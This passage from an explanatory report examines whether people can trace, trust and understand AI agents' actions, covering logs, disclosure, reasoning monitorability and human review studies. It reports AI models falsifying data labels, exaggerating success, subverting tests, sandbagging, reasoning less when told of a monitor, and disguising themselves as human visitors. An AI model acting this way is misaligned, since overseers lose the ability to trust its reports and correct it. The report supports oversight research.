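Chan and colleagues suggest combining logs to study how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another. The companies would have to agree to share their logs, and they would need a common identifier to match the entries. If an agent books a flight and a hotel for a user, for example, the airline's and hotel's records don't show that the bookings belong to one trip. Identifiers therefore matter to users too, because without them even cooperative companies may be unable to reconstruct a user's record.

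### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index shows how much of this information companies say they provide. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, such as documentation and demos, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent responded, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

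| What the Index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summaries of the reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A live "watch mode" or similar view of critical actions | 5 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
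| No documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| A stable, published name and set of internet addresses | 7 |

A third of the agents gave their users something close to a full trace. The figures are based on what companies publish, so paying customers may see more. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. The Index also describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, before OpenAI launched Dots.

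A documented stop control may be crude. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. A trace of such a run would satisfy premise 1, but premise 5 would still be false.

The hotel website's problem with Ana's booking is common. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked human. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that website operators can no longer tell a person from a legitimate agent or a bot copying their content. An operator who does not know that a visitor is an agent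 cannot warn its principal about it.

Companies that build agents on someone else's platform also can't see everything about how those agents work. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up agents from templates. These businesses cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of the agents.

### Privacy and power over the logs

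As agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agents reveals more about the person. Ana's logs, for example, contain her travel plans, budget and passport number. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or the deployers themselves could misuse that access for surveillance.

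One proposal is to collect more information only where the risk is higher. There is a precedent in finance, where the US futures regulator collects identifying details only on traders above a certain size. The proposal would also restrict who can read what. A researcher might get totals, or records without names, while an investigator could obtain a named person's records by showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator. Another option is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

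Some privacy protections also remove the record a principal would need. Model providers sell businesses the option of keeping no logs, though in 2024 Google's version still kept them for 72 hours. If the travel company and the hotel specialist had similar policies for their own logs, nobody could have explained Ana's booking to her a week later. Much of this conflict between privacy and transparency depends on who holds the log. If each company sent Ana its record of her booking and then deleted its own copy, she could investigate the mistake without leaving her travel history on their servers.

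Identifiers can also concentrate power. If websites accept only agents from approved deployers, people will have to use those deployers, even ones that log too much or support their language badly. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a system for agents to work together in which one global registry signs every agent's identity card. The card also sets the maximum permissions the agent can ever be given. Any website could check any agent against a single key, but whoever ran the registry could shut an agent out by refusing to sign its card. *AIP* avoids this for short-lived sub-agents by using the agent's public key as its identifier, which requires no registry, but the key alone does not show who is behind the agent.

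Chan and colleagues would start with voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for adding identifiers. Their model for certification is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or for large businesses. When an agent causes harm, courts and regulators could be more lenient with users who comply, so that websites would not have to turn away those who don't.

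Voluntary standards may not catch malicious users. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, but a smaller one for a principal who wants to follow her own agent, since she has no reason to hide its identity. However, she needs her deployer to adopt the standard, and it may not want to if it profits from keeping her record to itself.

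## Whether the record is true

If the travel company sent Ana the full trace of her booking, she could read every line and still not know whether it was true. Premise 2 can fail in three ways. A record lacks completeness if something that matters is missing from it, faithfulness if the reasons in it are not the ones the agent acted on, and integrity if the agent could have altered it.

In Ana's case, the sub-agent's trace is complete only if it includes the refundable room at 395 euros. It is faithful if the sub-agent really rejected that room to save five euros, not because the hotel's website listed the other room first. It has integrity if the sub-agent could not have deleted the line afterwards, though an unaltered trace can still give a false reason.

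### Records the agent writes and records it cannot reach

The closing message is the record users see most often, and it is weak evidence. The model that did the work also writes the message, so whatever misled the agent during the work is likely to mislead it again in the report. An agent that mistook the first hundred emails for the whole inbox will report in good faith that the inbox is clean. The mail server's log won't contain that error, because ordinary software counted the deletions as they happened.

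Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 jobs, and reports success on all 80 and on half of the 20 failures. Its reports of success are right 80 times out of 90, or 89 per cent of the time. If an outside log wrongly records only one of the 20 failures as a success, its success entries are right 80 times out of 81, or about 99 per cent of the time.

The log keeps this advantage only while the agent can't write to it. An agent that can edit the log might falsify it, and even if it never does, a reader can't rule that out. The deployer can prevent such edits by storing the log where the agent's credentials don't work. The user still has to trust the deployer, who can edit the log.

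| Record | What may be missing | Does it give the real reasons? | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's closing message | Whatever the agent left out or never noticed | Unknown | The agent writes it |
| Agent's reasoning text | Reasoning the model did without writing it down | Sometimes | The agent writes it, though the scaffolding may store it safely |
| Outside log of tool calls | Anything done through a tool that the log doesn't cover | It contains no reasons of its own | Not without write access |

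The mail server's log can show that 590 messages disappeared, but not why the school bulletin was among them. To learn why, a principal has to read what the model wrote, and often she gets only a version of it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. Each step from one to the next can lose information or add distortions. For example, a summary may drop the model's hesitations and corrections and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was.

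The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that up to 80 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI reported the finding in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

### Reports that hide failures

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists reports that conceal failures among the ways agents give misleading accounts of themselves. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, observed similar behavior when it evaluated Astra for OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Asking an agent whether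 its report is accurate is therefore a poor way to check it.

Apollo did not take the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour. In 41.1 per cent of samples at one high-effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, so it might behave differently outside tests.

Exaggeration appears to be much more common than falsification. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce a new final turn, and ran a monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 13.62 per cent of Astra's turns for lower-severity misconduct, against 19.46 per cent of Sol's. This category includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, among other things. The monitor flagged only 0.063 per cent of Astra's turns for more serious misconduct.

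### The case for reading an agent's reasoning

If an agent's reports are unreliable, its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers, may be more revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by about forty researchers from the leading AI companies and elsewhere, argues for monitoring it. The paper gives two reasons why a model might reveal its plans there, which it calls necessity and propensity.

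On hard enough tasks, these models have to write out some of their reasoning because of how they compute. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a design that passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. If a harmful plan requires such a series, some of the reasoning behind it has to be in the record.

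Propensity is a weaker basis for monitoring. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a monitor can catch some misconduct that way. But a chain of thought that shows no misconduct on an easy task is poor evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues add that even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

In an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025, an agent received a partly written program and had to make it pass all its unit tests, which are small checks that the code works. Sometimes the agent subverted the tests instead of writing working code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports that a monitor could be far more effective at catching this when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.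 The monitor could also be a weaker model than the agent, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini.

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. The reasoning might drift away from readable English if training rewards only correct answers, it might become less faithful if training rewards it for looking good, and new model designs might remove the need to write it out at all. The last danger depends on the design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which refines many words at once instead of writing them in order, was about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart.

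The position paper makes no recommendation on whether developers should show the chain of thought to users. Showing it would strengthen premise 1, because users could spot problems and report them. But it would weaken premise 2, because a company whose customers read the reasoning would be under pressure to train it to look safe.

### The measurements of 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but its tests of Astra, released in September, were much less reassuring.

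The tests measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer what a model did or will do from the available record. In one kind of test, OpenAI adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and asks the monitor whether the addition influenced the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem. In a third, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. OpenAI gives the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or the full record.

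As in 2025, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could read only the actions. But monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write less, and sometimes wrote nothing, and its short reasoning often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, so the main failure was that its reasoning was incomplete.

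Some of the failures concerned faithfulness. In one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, yet the reasoning looked like an independent case for each answer. The prompt's influence was hard to detect even in longer texts.

| Measurement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
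| Difficulty of maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning-only monitor caught, after an instruction to evade it | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

The UK AI Security Institute's maths result weakens the argument from necessity because the model can now do more tasks without writing out its reasoning. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

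The first row concerns a model's control over its own reasoning. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then answered correctly. Such control does not always make a model hard to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on the instruction and the test.

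OpenAI also tested whether telling Astra about a monitor changed its behavior. In a closed test, OpenAI instructed the model to attack a decoy. When the prompt mentioned no monitor, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt said that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the same monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor with access to the full record still caught every successful attack.

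Actions reveal less when the misconduct is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, because it looks like lack of ability. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on coding tasks and evade detection, and the first layer of its production monitor caught 2.1 per cent of cases, even with the full record. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

The argument from necessity did hold up in another test. OpenAI asked Astra to do a programming job while secretly solving a maths problem that it could not solve without written reasoning. A monitor with the full record detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

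These results measure whether monitors succeed, not whether the stated reasons are true. Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor that read the reasoning could identify which answers had changed, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the final answers. The monitor's success therefore did not show whether the reasoning was true. A monitor's failure does not show that the reasoning was false either, because the monitor may have misjudged an accurate text.

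Developers may be able to recover some of what they have lost. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to increase

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*),

the amount that the reasoning *Z* tells a reader about the output *O* once the reader already knows the prompt *X*. They tried this on a small model that they had first trained to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, and Anwar and colleagues have yet to show that the gains survive further training.

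People who had jointly warned of the decline disagreed about it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said it was "extremely concerning" that Astra solved problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI is fairly confident that directly grading the reasoning did not cause the decline, though such grading did occur for some earlier models.

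### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

During the later stages of training, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. If the grader can see the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. In the worst case, it keeps misbehaving but stops mentioning it, which makes the record less accurate even though it looks better.

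Anthropic made this mistake in about 8 per cent of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The same mistake affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have found it. At a rate of 8 per cent, the chance that none of the 100 samples would contain the mistake is about 1 in 4,000. However, the inspector would have to know what to look for, and Redwood suspects that nobody had that job.

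Redwood praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake, which affected 1.5 per cent of the training runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking, among other models. It concluded that the damage was probably slight, because access to the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores and the model's monitorability score had stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

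Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80 per cent of the concern. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the graders marked it down each time, that would be 15 in every million runs overall, too few to move an average score. But the training was so large that even this share might have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal. The review puts the chance that the model learned to suppress something of this kind at about 3 per cent.

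Ordinary training on a model's answers may be a bigger problem than the accidents. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because this training spills over into the reasoning. If that is right, keeping graders away from the chain of thought will not be enough to keep it faithful.

### What being watched does to conduct

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a principal who sees a result but not the effort behind it. The result also depends on luck, so pay based on it alone rewards some lazy workers and punishes some diligent ones. Holmström showed that a second signal can improve the contract whenever it contains information about effort that the result doesn't.

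Call the result *x*, the extra signal *y* and the effort *a*. The signal is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together can be split up as

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*).

In that case, once the principal knows the result, she learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Rainfall is a useful signal for a landowner who employs a farmer. The farmer can't influence the rain, but a poor harvest suggests idleness if the rain was good and not if there was a drought. Even a noisy signal helps, provided the contract gives it the right weight.

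This supports keeping traces of AI agents. In the fruit-fly study, only a review of the agent's method exposed its shortcut. Holmström's contracts apply less well to AI agents, which don't work for pay. The closest equivalent to pay is the score in training, although a principal can also use the signal to decide which agent to trust with the next job. His result also requires a fixed link between the signal and effort, and that link breaks if the agent can write whatever the reader wants to see.

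Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that observation can do harm even when nobody falsifies anything. In his model, an expert wants to appear able. Letting others see the expert's actions, as opposed to their consequences, can lead the expert to ignore what he knows and do what people expect of an able expert.

Suppose a manager hires advisers to choose between an established supplier and a newcomer. The established supplier is the right choice in 60 per cent of cases. Half the advisers are skilled and always find the right answer, while the evidence the others gather is no better than a coin toss. No adviser knows which kind she is, and each wants the manager to think she is skilled so that he renews her contract.

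Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled advisers all follow their evidence. The established firm is recommended by 60 skilled and 50 unskilled advisers, so 55 per cent of its supporters are skilled. The newcomer is recommended by 40 skilled and 50 unskilled advisers, so 44 per cent of its supporters are skilled. If the manager sees only the recommendation before deciding whether to renew an adviser's contract, an adviser who recommends the established firm looks more likely to be skilled. An adviser whose evidence favours the newcomer therefore does best to recommend the established firm anyway, and once they all do this, every recommendation is the same.

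| What the manager sees before renewal | What advisers do | Right choices | What he learns about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result only | Follow their evidence | 75% | An adviser who was right is skilled with a probability of 67%; one who was wrong is unskilled |
| The recommendation only | Always choose the established firm | 60% | Nothing |

The manager who watches the recommendation gets worse choices and can't tell good advisers from bad. But if each supplier were the right choice half the time, neither recommendation would look more skilled and the pressure would disappear. In this example, the pressure also disappears if the manager learns whether the choice was right before deciding on renewal. Prat likewise found that observing actions and observing consequences can complement each other.

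The doubtful assumption for an AI agent is that it acts to impress whoever is judging it, but training may produce similar behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Customers may add to the pressure if they keep agents whose steps look competent, whatever the results.

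Unlike Prat's manager, principals of AI agents can also test an agent repeatedly on tasks with known answers and judge it by results. Choosing not to look at its actions would be riskier for them than for Prat's manager, since an agent can do lasting damage while producing a good result. A better compromise is to keep the record for investigating problems but not reward the agent for how the record reads. Principals may even welcome conformity when the expected action is the cautious one, but they then learn little about what the agent does unobserved.

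### When a better-informed human gets asked less

More information can also change how often an agent lets a human decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI agent who share the same payoff but each see only part of the situation. The agent can act at once, wait for the human to approve the action or switch the agent off, or shut itself down. In an earlier version, the human knew everything the agent knew, and the agent never had a reason to avoid the off switch.

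Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side better information never lowers the expected payoff if both play as well as possible. If the human knows everything the agent knows, one of the best plans has the agent always wait. But in some cases, telling the human more, though not everything, makes the agent wait less.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the deletion code is type A or type B, all with equal probability. Only the agent sees the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives zero:

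| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human knows only the first digit of her version, the best plan is for the agent always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she knows the full version number, the best plan is for the agent to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B. When the agent asks, she can infer that the code is type B, so she refuses on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage, and approves otherwise. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but she no longer has a say in half the cases.

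Letting the agent send her more messages can have the same effect if it still can't tell her everything it has seen. A principal who gets a summary is usually in this position. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common. The human in the example is better off.

The assumption that both sides have partial knowledge clearly applies to AI agents, but the assumption of a shared payoff often does not, because a deployer's interests may differ from a user's. The model also assumes a single decision, a perfectly rational human and approval that takes her no effort. It gives no weight to keeping the decision for its own sake. A principal who cares about that can insist that the agent always ask, which in this example would lower the average payoff from 4/3 to 7/6.

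## Whether people can follow what they are shown

A complete and accurate trace is no use to a principal who can't follow it. Premise 3 requires her to understand the record, and the first obstacle is its length. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the resulting log of 7,230 words would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Their answer was wrong (the right one is Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts). Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably have answered the question in less time than it takes to read the log.

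Epperson and colleagues chose this question because the agents kept failing it, so the log may be longer than usual. But the five developers they interviewed said a single task might produce 50 to 100 messages or more. These developers saved everything in one text file and read it afterwards to find where the agents had gone wrong. Passi and Singh add that even with all this information, users often can't work out why an agent relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy halfway through. The relevant information may be scattered across the plan, the tool calls and the agent's memory.

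### Correct numbers from the wrong method

A reader also needs to know how the work should be done. The laboratory in the fruit-fly case was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine research tasks in a way scientists would accept. The agent that compared the flies' speeds with a light on and off had in effect copied one fly's numbers for all the others.

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 3. An agent that copies the middle fly's result five times also reports an average of 3, but it loses the differences between the flies, which a scientist needs to judge how far to trust the average. If it had copied the last fly's result, it would have reported 5. The real agent happened to copy a fly whose result was close to the average.

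The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". He could recognise the fault in the agent's steps because he knew the laboratory's rule was to compute per fly and then average. Someone who didn't know the rule could have read the same steps and found nothing odd. The team also had a reason to look at the steps, because it was studying the agents' methods. A laboratory that only wanted the speeds might have read only the output file.

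### How experienced developers check agents

Most principals are not running a study of their agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise agents at work. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week or more. They described four kinds of oversight work:

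- Setting limits and standing instructions before a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Planning with the agent, which includes breaking a large task into small ones.
- Watching the agent while it runs.
- Reviewing the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing and rarely watched an agent run. Most never actively looked at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers had already split the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly.

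Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One of them spent a long time trying to understand a program just to make a small change, such as changing the font size. When an agent fixed one bug, a careful reviewer had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed other parts too. The developers dealt with this by taking shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it misleads |
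|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skim the code, the agent's reasons or its summary | The fault is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reader wouldn't recognise a fault |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

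Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can examine everything an agent does and still save time by using it. One developer argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement, they could stop reading the code altogether. That is true, but such a guarantee is difficult to get. In the fruit-fly task, for example, the wrong method passed the test. At least one developer did read and approve every line of serious code, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked.

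The study has limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers, and most participants were at well-funded technology firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. They gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Because the developers were describing their own work, the interviews can't show how many faults they missed by taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to struggle more, but did not test this.

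*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study of software practitioners, similarly found that showing an agent's reasoning helps people monitor the agent only if they can keep up with the reasoning and make sense of it. One participant said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

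They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards finding this kind of evidence.

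| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without targeted testing. The largest drop came between the second and third rows, where participants checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks a participant produced the evidence that exposed the defect but misread it. All the code was on the screen, so more disclosure would not have solved the problem.

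The share of silent defects that participants fixed increased with programming skill, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. After three tasks the participants saw how their programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They aimed their checks better but didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

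A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success is enough to restore their trust.

The 39 per cent figure is specific to this study. The researchers planted the defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. One participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low. Even this level of review has some value. If an agent left silent defects in 10 of every 100 programs, reviewers like these would reduce the number to about 6, though their confidence would be a poor guide to which programs were still defective.

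### Whether a better display helps

A better display might help people catch errors they miss in an ordinary trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to design one for Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

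The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible order of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly. But participants found it hard to judge an answer when the display showed too little of the process.

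For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged finished runs with the ordinary trace and with the redesigned display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
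|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesigned display helped people find errors sooner, but they found no more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from participants who no longer rejected right answers. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. A plausible cause is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met in its trace, even if the agent was mistaken, which made its errors more convincing.

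The participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. Several said they would not make such an effort in everyday life. People who notice an error may also be unable to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

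Experiments with older automated systems give more support to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments, more than half of them on military tasks such as directing drones. The more transparent displays typically added the system's reasons, predictions or uncertainty. In three of the six experiments where people had to respond to the system's proposals, they decided more accurately when they saw more of this information. Only two of the 17 studies found that the extra information increased mental workload.

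The results were less encouraging when the automation did more. In a study by Skraaning and Jamieson, which the review covers, licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. In experiments where the screens showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, the operators noticed more deviations, responded faster and reported less workload. In a later experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. These screens brought no clear benefit. The operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's own data less often, possibly because they were watching the agent's screens instead.

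Of these experiments, the whole-plant one is most like supervising an AI agent, which also takes many steps and usually reports them in a separate window. In the drone experiments, people chose between a few proposals using criteria such as speed and fuel. Users of AI agents often have no such criteria. Van de Merwe and colleagues also point out that participants in 12 of the 17 studies were not experts in the task, and that some studies had as few as ten participants.

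### What automation does to the people who supervise it

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long worried that people may become less able to follow a system over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps an operator in practice. The operator is then less prepared to deal with failures, which are the hardest cases, but is still responsible for them.

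People who stop doing a task and only watch it tend to lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Better automation can make these problems worse, because a supervisor who almost never sees a failure is less likely to notice one.

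Mitchell and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and newcomers to a job may never learn the skills that checking requires. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which begins when tired reviewers approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as success and train on them, agents will learn to write more reports of that kind, which make careful review even less likely.

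Researchers have tested only part of this argument on agents. Experiments show that people miss many of the errors agents make and remain confident, and interviews show that experienced developers take shortcuts. The evidence that skills decline comes mostly from chatbots and other automation. One study Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but it did not measure how well anyone checks an agent's work. The evidence for agents is mainly personal accounts. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user said that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

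Some of the data from agents even suggest the opposite. In the experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing defects than people who seldom did, and the participants as a group fixed more silent defects after they had seen their first results. Neither finding refutes the claim, because the first compares different people at one moment and the second covers a single session. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many planted errors they catch.

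It is also hard to tell how much of the failure is due to automation bias, because Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed the same code believing a human had written it. Some of the defects may have been difficult to find regardless of who reviewers thought wrote the code.

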